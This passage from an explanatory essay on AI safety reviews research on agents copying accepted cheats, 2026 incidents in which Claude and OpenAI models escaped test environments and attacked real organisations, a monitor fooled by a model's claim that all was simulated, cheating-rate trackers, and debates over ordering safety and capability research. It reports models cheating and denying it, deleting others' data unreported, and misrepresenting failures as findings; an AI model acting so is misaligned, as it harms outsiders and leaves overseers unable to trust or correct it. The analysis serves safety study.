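| One accepted cheat in the file | GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 68% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem in the same conversation | GPT-5.6 Luna | 32% | 70% |
| The same, but a new agent takes over with only written notes | GPT-5.6 Luna | 32% | 39% |

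The 44% in the first row is surprising because few agents cheated alone. Agents in teams read in their instructions that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and this sentence is the likely cause. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions and left the file empty, 4 of 68 did. The sentence therefore explains some of the cheating that looks like the influence of teammates.

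An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may only show agents a method that works. The results support both explanations. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the file labeled it accepted than when the file labeled it rejected. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings from an honest agent worked best early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the file had no labels, compared with 82% if the file had already marked the cheat as accepted.

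Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from the honest agents held the share to 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

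The network figures are weaker evidence of copying than those in the table. Vaid chose only where the first cheater went, so later clusters of cheating may partly reflect problems that tempted all the agents. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail and no one cheat. The cheating did not last in the networks either, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

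These percentages probably do not apply to most work. Agents could not pass any of the problems honestly, whereas ordinary jobs usually offer an honest way to succeed. All the tasks involved programming, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on one model. Not every model behaves this way, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The experiments do show that a model can follow a rule when tested alone and then break it after reading other agents' work.

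### When testing each part is enough

Separate parts have practical advantages. Testers can examine a small part more thoroughly than a large system, engineers can limit what the part does, and owners can replace it without rebuilding the rest. Companies stopped most of the data thefts on Willison's list by blocking the route the data took out of the system, without needing a model that could resist every hidden instruction.

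Testers can find some group faults by examining one agent at a time, if they give it what its teammates would supply. The ordinary test left this out and so missed the fault. In many of Vaid's experiments, a single live agent worked with a file that Vaid had prepared. A company could do the same before putting its agents into teams.

Testing the parts separately is enough if all of these conditions hold:

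- The tests cover whatever the other parts might send to this one.
- Limits on the part hold no matter what the other parts do. Software that blocks every outgoing message meets this condition, but a model's promise to ignore strangers does not.
- Harmless outputs from several parts cannot add up to something harmful.
- Nobody adds or changes a part without repeating the relevant tests.

An agent that sorts one company's invoices and can write only to a single table might meet these conditions. A personal assistant whose owner keeps connecting new tools does not, and meeting them would be harder still in an open market of agents. With 20 optional tools, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 sets of three and more than a million combinations in all.

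Designers can avoid most of that testing if they know which combination is dangerous. Meta suggests that each tool could carry a label listing which of Meta's three properties it has. Someone who connects 20 tools could then read 20 labels and rule out any set that has all three properties without testing it. This works for data theft because people understand how it happens, but nobody can yet write such labels for the skills that might combine into a general AI system.

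## Are abilities arriving before the judgement and safety work they need?

Testers can guard only against faults they think to look for. In 2026, AI companies found that some of their models could break into real computer systems but did not reliably recognise when to stop. The break-ins happened during the companies' own tests, so the records are unusually detailed.

### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth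 incident, from January. Other companies, including Meta and Google, have also disclosed incidents.

All four Anthropic incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve hidden information. Each model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. The instructions put no limits on where the model could look. Anthropic had left off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do.

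| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that its targets were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
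| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Explained them as features of a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Decided it was in a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |

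Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise its connections' security certificates and partly because the date was in 2026. When security companies' automatic scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

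Anthropic later tested whether the model could have recognised that the systems were real. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of computer output from the incident in isolation, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled the output as real in only three cases, about 1%.

The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When they strengthened the signs of a real network just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

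Instructions also became less effective quickly. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in 40% when the model had taken three more steps since reading it.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it changed its view and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It now identifies two faults, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (being willing to cause harm in order to complete a task). Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. METR agreed to investigate independently.

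### Faulty set-up, poor judgement or bad goals?

The set-up was at fault. Anthropic believes none of these incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and says clear instructions about which systems were in bounds would probably have helped too.

But a similar incident happened without any such error. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents running on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions in a British evaluation. The OpenAI models that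 reached Hugging Face had to break through the kind of barrier that was missing from Anthropic's exercises.

Poor judgement explains more of what happened. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but wrongly treated the attack as authorised. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had given permission. That looks like a mistake that better information can correct. Mythos 5 is a harder case because better information had far less effect on its actions than on what it wrote.

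Whether Mythos 5 also had bad goals depends on what counts as a goal. It pursued only the hidden information it had been told to find, but it was willing to harm outsiders to complete its task. Neither its developers nor the public would endorse that willingness, so this was a failure of alignment as well as judgement.

The model's account of itself may also have been unreliable. When researchers interrupted the run to ask whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, or 27% if they described the answer as private. When it acknowledged possible harm, they asked why it was continuing. It then took back its answer in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Anthropic considers the effect of privacy small and found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading.

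Better abilities made these faults more dangerous. Mythos 5 took about 1,300 actions between choosing its plan and publishing the package, including a long search for an email provider that would let it register an account. A weaker model with the same disregard for evidence would probably have failed to register one.

Anthropic had a chance to reduce the problem before release. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that had become impossible for a legitimate reason, where only accepting failure earned a reward. The version trained without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls dropping the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more training on such tasks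 averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

An early form of the safety work already existed, but Anthropic left it out because the benefit was hard to measure and the inconvenience was obvious. This omission is stronger evidence than the break-ins alone that abilities are arriving before the safety work they need, because careful isolation would have prevented the break-ins.

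Anthropic's checks had also fallen behind. Its tests before release had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the exercise's limits. One monitor, an AI model that reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim in Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers deleted that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. A newer monitor that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably, but Anthropic introduced it only after the incidents.

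Some later models behave better. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But the older Opus 4.6 did so in 21% of runs, so restraint has not risen steadily across generations. The two newest models took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were correct, which makes it hard to predict what they would do on the real internet.

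### Cheating and mistakes in other work

The models in the incidents had been instructed to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Milder versions are common, however. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

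The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on more ordinary tasks. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent was asked to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

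The rates for the Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 models below come from Gray Swan's own page, and the others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
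| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated about an eighth as often as its older Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a more capable model does not necessarily cheat more. But being newer does not guarantee a low rate of cheating. Gemini 4 Hydrogen came out within a week of Neon and cheated more than twice as often as Neon. How developers train each model probably explains much of the difference, though the rates alone cannot confirm this.

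Even a low cheating rate produces many cases when people use a model heavily. An agent that cheated in 0.8% of runs would cheat 8,000 times a day if it ran a million times a day. The tests may also miss cheating that is too subtle for their designers to notice.

Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, which measures something closer to professional judgement. Hong reports that six models failed to meet Epoch's standard for employees in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of ability. Top results on conventional tests therefore don't guarantee that a model can do this work to a professional standard.

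In October, the best models' output met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Hong and colleagues count a task with this score as failed, because someone still has to find and fix the remaining faults. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. For instance, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their limit on text too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

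Epoch has handed one job, making basic charts, over to AI because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. A false finding in a safety experiment may not be as easy to notice as a faulty chart, and researchers who relied on it might release a dangerous system.

### Which research will AI speed up first?

If AI is more useful where people can easily check its work, it may speed up some kinds of AI research well before others. Wehner's *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to forecast which areas will be the first to advance ten times as fast as today with AI's help.

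Suppose AI speeds up capability research (work that makes AI systems stronger or cheaper) tenfold in 2030, but doesn't do the same for safety research until 2032. In those two years, capability research would make 20 years of progress at today's pace, while safety research would make two. If safety research sped up first, researchers might solve the main safety problems before anyone urgently needed the solutions.

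Wehner compares five areas of each kind of research. The safety areas are:

- interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model
- alignment theory
- scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors
- AI control, which limits the harm that a misaligned system could do
- tests for dangerous abilities

The capability areas are pretraining algorithms, later training, data, scaffolding and efficiency. Wehner rates every area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher rating means that AI should be able to speed the work up sooner. If xᵢ is an area's rating on factor i and wᵢ is the weight of that factor, then

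score = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ

Averaging Wehner's ratings across the five areas of each kind gives the following comparison.

| Factor | Weight | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks are short | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Work is routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| AI has plenty of examples to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Success is easy to measure | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
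| Labour is scarcer than computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| A misaligned AI is unlikely to sabotage the work | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Companies have a commercial reason to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Scaffolding and efficiency have the highest scores, 7.35 and 7.09, because progress in them is easy to measure and profitable. Alignment theory has the lowest, 4.04. But pretraining algorithms score 5.37, below three of the five safety areas, because researchers need so much computing power to test them.

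The forecast depends heavily on two factors that nearly cancel out, since capability research gains about as much from being easy to measure as it loses from needing computing power. If ease of measuring success had no weight, the averages would be almost equal, at about 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities. The weight on scarce labour would have to more than double, to about 5.4, before safety research had a higher average.

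Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers not to rely on it too much. The ratings combine Wehner's judgements with those of three AI chatbots, and they don't account for how easily researchers can divide up the work or where people would remain the bottleneck.

A commenter argues that the ratings for task length will soon be wrong. Once AI can handle tasks that last a week, developers may need a week or more to learn whether a change has improved it, unless they find a quicker test. Much safety research could still be done in tasks that take minutes or hours. If so, capability research would slow down just as AI became good at it. Efficiency research would not slow down in this way, because it does not aim to change what the model can do.

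Anthropic's choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 supports Wehner's point about measurement. Employees could tell immediately which version was more convenient, while the difference in alignment was within the tests' normal variation. An automated researcher rewarded for measurable progress would face the same imbalance and would probably make the same choice repeatedly.

### When would a lag be most dangerous?

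The harm from a lag in safety research depends on how capable AI is at the time. There is a reasonable case that a lag is most dangerous when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning better than people at research and planning but not yet by an overwhelming margin.

Before that stage, a misaligned system has few ways to threaten humanity as a whole. A system about as clever as a person would struggle to build an independent power base or run a leading AI laboratory in secret, because it would need huge amounts of computing power and many people would be looking for it. It could still cause serious harm on a smaller scale, as the break-ins suggest.

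Long after that stage, safety may again require less effort. By then, researchers and their AI systems would have had a lot of practice aligning powerful machines and might know how to build one that needs little supervision, just as engineers eventually learn to build a safe boiler without constant trials.

In the middle stage of AI development, AI can do enormous damage and the methods for keeping it safe are still new. Safety and capabilities research are also most likely to progress at different rates during this stage, because AI may be superhuman in some fields and mediocre in others, and is likely to excel first where success is easy to measure. While people still do most of the work, neither kind of research can get far ahead. If AI eventually becomes excellent at every kind of research, companies can speed up whichever they choose.

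This argument is weakest on the final stage. It assumes that people keep AI under control long enough to gain the necessary practice, but a new kind of AI could make much of that practice useless. Some alignment questions may also be closer to philosophy than to engineering. Nobody can reliably score answers to such questions, so AI might remain poor at them even after surpassing people in science. The danger would then keep growing instead of passing its peak.

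### Ways to change the order

Wehner thinks speeding up safety research is more practical than slowing down capabilities research, because outsiders can start without anyone's permission. They can turn vague safety problems into experiments with clear results, for example by training small models to misbehave and comparing methods of detecting the misbehaviour. They can also write detailed research plans, so that AI has to supply less insight, and publish failed experiments and working notes for AI to learn from.

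AI companies could help by giving safety researchers a new model a month before their own capability teams use it, or by reserving a fixed share of computing power for automated safety research. If research moved ten times faster than it does today, a month's head start would allow as much work as ten months do now. But rivals could catch up while the capability teams waited, so a company might hesitate to offer the head start alone.

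AI could also be useful outside safety research. AI that forecasts the effects of new technology could help governments prepare. Systems that negotiate treaties or check compliance with them could help rivals agree not to race. Better computer security would make powerful models harder to steal, and better monitoring could detect an engineered disease early. If tools like these improved public decisions before AI transformed AI research, institutions would be better prepared for that change.

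Developers could bring protective tools forward by collecting the right training data, devising good tests, building specialised scaffolding and persuading institutions to adopt the tools. For popular products, this may save only weeks or months, because companies would build them soon anyway. It could save more time for tools with few customers, such as those for treaty verification. When AI is advancing quickly, even a few months might be enough for a protective tool to arrive before the danger it addresses.

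Some of these tools could also increase the risks. A small group could use better coordination to seize power, and a country able to commit itself irrevocably to a threat could use that ability for extortion. Work on scaffolding or research assistants for safety may also speed up capability research, a risk that Wehner accepts.

A stricter proposal would restrict the use of AI in capability research while encouraging its use elsewhere. Hospitals, forecasters and security teams could keep using the strongest models, but AI companies could not use thousands of copies of those models to develop the next ones. This would target the most worrying kind of acceleration while keeping most of AI's benefits.

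Permitted work is hard to tell from forbidden work. An agent that makes a medical model run more cheaply may discover a method that makes every model cheaper. Interpretability researchers use many of the same tools as people who train models. The program code alone would often be ambiguous, so inspectors would probably have to look at who was using large amounts of computing power and why. Companies would also need a common rule, since any company that obeyed one alone would fall behind the others.

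### Do general models make the order hard to choose?

All these proposals assume that abilities can arrive in different orders. This is doubtful for general models, because training a stronger one may improve its programming, forecasting and experimental work at the same time. Wehner acknowledges that AI might speed up every area of research almost at once, in which case the ratings would matter much less.

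Abilities are rising together on Epoch's index, but not evenly. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The six-point gap between its mathematics and software scores is larger than the four-point overall gap between Astra and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than Astra overall but higher in software. Computers can check answers in both mathematics and software engineering, so the gap between either of them and a field such as alignment theory may well be wider.

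Even a short gap could matter. If capability research sped up tenfold and safety research did the same only three months later, capabilities would gain 30 months of progress at today's pace during those three months, while safety would gain three.

Even if models became equally good at both kinds of research at the same time, companies would still have to decide how to divide their computing power between them. The order would then depend mainly on which research each company had a reason to pay for. Wehner gives commercial incentives a weight of only 0.5, but in that case they would matter more than any other factor in the table, and they favour capability research by 9.1 to 4.0. Anthropic says it will not accept another compromise like the one it made with Mythos 5 as it trains more powerful models. That promise will be hardest to keep when users again prefer the less safe version.

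## Could partial progress be the safer course?

Many AI developers see an incomplete system as a safeguard because they expect it to fail while it is too weak to do much harm. They want to learn from those failures before building anything stronger. Other researchers would leave out a dangerous component on purpose. Others think critics exaggerate the danger of half-built AI because missing abilities and slow adoption already keep the damage small.

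### Learning while failures are small

Dileep George, who expects people to adapt as problems appear, has pointed out that AI will not develop infinitely fast. If its abilities grow gradually, its first harms should be small, and people will have time to notice them and respond. OpenAI argued similarly in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that releasing its models step by step gives society time to adjust and lets the company learn things from real use that it could not have predicted in the laboratory.

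Real use exposes faults that testing misses. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool that the medical software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use for an early warning. The same flaw could have done far more damage in a system that treated patients by itself.

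In his reply to George, Steven Byrnes doubts that people will draw the right conclusion from small problems, even if those do come first. In early 2020, commentators compared COVID deaths so far with flu deaths, although cases were growing on a predictable exponential curve. (A toll of 10 that doubles every three days passes 10,000 within a month.) Byrnes fears a similar response to AI, in which people fix each small fault in a way that works only for small faults, then take the fact that it was small as proof that AI is harmless. Companies that profit from AI have a strong incentive to encourage this.

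Byrnes also thinks the warning period could be very short. Researchers might spend years on a new kind of algorithm that performs worse than language models, and hardly anyone would pay attention. By the time it did well enough to alarm people, dangerous systems might be a couple of years away or less. He guesses that the world would by then have enough chips to run tens to hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs. This objection is much weaker for language models, which governments and the public have watched closely for several years.

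A capable system may also stop failing in ways people can see. Officers who plan a coup usually wait until they expect to win, rather than staging a series of weak attempts. A misaligned AI with the same foresight could grow more dangerous while its safety record improved.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the race to superintelligence, doubt that lessons from weak systems will still apply to strong ones. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI weak enough to study safely will differ in many critical ways from the first one powerful enough to take control permanently. Researchers have to allow for all the important differences in advance, which Yudkowsky and Soares think would be very hard even in a mature science, and hopeless in a field that does not understand the systems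 it produces.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that imperfect alignment could be tolerable in a well-understood AI. But they deny that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time will produce a future that is 95% good, because it may behave well for reasons that disappear once it has more power. They suspect that AI ability will leap suddenly, but their argument does not depend on it.

The break-ins of 2026 provide evidence for both sides. They did limited damage, and Anthropic learned a lot from them about how its models reason. But it found three of them only by searching old records after OpenAI had disclosed its own. "Notice and adapt" works poorly if nobody is looking for problems. Anthropic's newest models also recognised some of its later simulations as simulations. The better models become at recognising a test, the less testers can infer from it about behaviour in the real world. Yudkowsky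 and Soares worry about this kind of difference between tests and the real world.

### Can safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

If small failures are valuable, preventing them has a downside. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) develop this idea into an argument against safety measures in their philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. If she falls now she may break a few bones, and if she falls from much higher up she will die. The bystander should therefore refuse. The version about AI has four premises:

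- A safety failure will happen at some point.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues know this sounds implausible, and they offer it as a puzzle in which anyone who works on safety has to decide which premise to reject. They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel does not become more dangerous over time.

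The most natural premise to reject is that failure is certain. As an invented example, suppose the damage from a failure equals the square of the AI's power, so a failure at power 10 does 100 units of damage and one at power 20 does 400. If failure is still certain, a safety measure that postpones the first failure from power 10 to power 20 quadruples the damage. But the measure reduces the expected damage if it also lowers the chance of any failure below a quarter.

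Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough. Every safeguard depends on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators. Getting closer to perfect safety also takes increasing precision, while random damage takes none. And if AI strengthened safety and danger equally, danger would eventually exceed safety for a while by chance, and the later that happened, the more powerful the AI would be.

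These are reasons to worry about continued AI development, but they don't show that withholding safety measures is the best response. If someone can persuade developers to stop, the safety measures do no harm. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument might support a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware, and either would be a more direct remedy than leaving AI unsafe.

The argument also puts too much weight on the first failure. In one of the paper's own examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack much larger, since the town is now the first target, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that the village should be saved, but reply that AI is less predictable and that a small disaster might frighten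 people into preventing a larger one.

That reply depends on people learning from small disasters, and the paper gives George little support on this point. It says a climber may learn less from a minor fall than from a broken ankle. For precision, it also defines a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, though it says other definitions would work. By that definition, nothing in 2026 was a failure, and the early failure that the argument recommends would be one of the worst industrial disasters in history.

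The paper finds that measures to reduce the harm from a failure may make its timing more variable, even if they leave the average timing unchanged. That variability raises average damage when damage rises steeply with power. With the squared damage above, a certain failure at power 5 does 25 units of damage. An even chance of failure at power 2 or power 8 has the same average power but does 34 units on average.

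The paper's best concession is that handles fixed to the rock make climbing easier but also give the climber something to grab when she slips. Current AI safety measures include some like these handles and some like chalk, which only makes climbing easier. The automatic check in Anthropic's coding agent is partly like chalk, because it lets the agent work unattended without asking permission. Cutting a test computer off from the internet is closer to a handle, because it limits the damage from whatever the model tries. But it works only until a model can break through the barrier, as OpenAI's models did.

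### Designs that leave out agency

Developers could leave out whatever would make a strong system dangerous, instead of waiting for a weak one to fail. People most often propose leaving out agency.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that general ability could come from a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task. To design a power station, one service drafts several plans with their costs and risks, another looks for faults in them, and people choose a plan. If the job needs a skill that no existing service has, a further service develops one. The whole collection could eventually handle almost any task, but no part of it would need a lasting goal. A translation service, for example, might have vast knowledge of the world and use it only to translate.

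AI could still speed up AI research in this scheme, because research consists of tasks that services can do. People would guide the work from outside and could follow it much more easily than they could follow an agent that rewrote itself. Drexler thought agents were possible, but he expected that by the time anyone built a powerful one, the rest of the world would already have services of comparable ability. He also accepted that such services could help criminals or help someone build a dangerous agent.

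Aguirre's rule against combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence still allows a system to have any two of them. For example, a self-driving car can act alone because it only drives, and a chatbot can discuss anything because a person decides what to do with the answer. The rule resembles Meta's Rule of Two for agents, except that these properties are matters of degree, so a company could add a little autonomy each month without ever crossing an obvious line.

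Aguirre therefore relies more on law than on definitions. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm it did even if they had not been negligent. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from lawsuits. The most capable systems would need safety guarantees before anyone built them. Security features in the chips, like those in modern phones, would enforce limits on computing power.

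Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the most cited researchers in AI, would separate understanding from action altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but does not act in it. One part produces theories that might account for the data. A second part answers questions by consulting all the theories, giving each as much weight as the data justify:

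P(answer | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)

Besides helping scientists, such a system could act as a guardrail for agents that other people build. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and block the action if that chance is too high. Suppose that, based on the data, the system assigns 99% of the weight to theories in which an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, and 1% to a theory in which the chance is 50%. The combined estimate is about 0.6%. If the limit is 0.5%, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that used only the most probable theory would have estimated 0.1% and allowed the action.

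### Who would add the missing part?

In 2016 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tool AIs would lose out to agents, partly for the economic reason that a tool has to wait for its user. If a job takes 100 steps of ten seconds each, and a person needs a minute to approve each step, an agent working alone would finish in about 17 minutes, while the supervised tool would take almost two hours. A company that removed the approvals could do about seven times as much work in the same time.

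Gwern also thought an agent would be better at thinking, as well as at getting things done, because it can choose which data to look at, which experiment to try and when to stop calculating. The ARC-AGI-3 games that GPT-6 Astra mastered illustrate this, because a player can discover the rules only by acting and seeing what happens.

Drexler held that agents offer no compelling value beyond what services provide, and that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. But as *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* notes, he says little about when people would want an agent. In Byrnes's example, most entrepreneurs might prefer to stay in charge and ask an AI for advice, but it takes only one who would rather have AI start 100,000 businesses at once than start a single business themselves. A law requiring human managers would not help much, since the owner could hire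 people to sign whatever the AI decided.

Events since then mostly support Gwern. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, autonomy still lagged behind other abilities, and AI companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had leading models that worked as agents, and Anthropic had replaced human approval with automatic checks as the default for its coding agent. Mollick's business test was only an experiment, but in it an AI made the kind of strategic decision that Drexler thought people would keep for themselves.

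Drexler was right about some things. In a retrospective written four years after his report, he said that his model of how people would develop and organise AI still fitted well, although language models were nothing like the technology he had expected. Companies break large jobs into smaller ones and give them to separate models. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he maintains that people can steer even superintelligent abilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents. However, he expected agents to appear in a world that already had powerful services of every kind, which others could use for defence. Capable agents have instead arrived while many of those services are still poor or missing.

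Developers are therefore unlikely to keep agency out voluntarily, and anyone with access to a good enough tool may be able to add it, although this doesn't make a system dangerous while it lacks agency. Even a Scientist AI could become the core of an agent if someone repeatedly asked it which action was most likely to achieve a goal and used cheap scaffolding to connect its answers to a computer. Aguirre's plan at least addresses the incentive, because it would make the forbidden combination expensive, but it depends on governments acting faster than the companies do.

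Bengio's guardrail depends least on restraint, because it assumes that other people will build agents. It also addresses a weakness that the 2026 break-ins revealed in an existing monitor, which accepted Mythos 5's written claim that everything around it was simulated. A Scientist AI would treat that claim as one more observation to explain, and could consider that the model was wrong. No one knows whether it would do this reliably. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. But a guardrail has to be about as capable as the agent it watches, and the companies with the most computing power have used it for agents.

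### Slow adoption as a safeguard

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that partly built AI poses any catastrophic risk. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Electric generators barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

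The same delays appear in AI. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, including criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety is a major reason for the delays. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because it could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because practice on real roads could kill someone.

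They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that gradual adoption also protects people against misaligned systems. Organisations test technology in minor roles first, so a system that takes orders too literally will fail while little is at stake. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it control of a factory. They regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

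Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show this. For comparison, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can calculate the probability of catastrophic misalignment today, because there is no set of similar past cases and no precise model. The same objection applies to any figure for the monthly risk from a half-built system.

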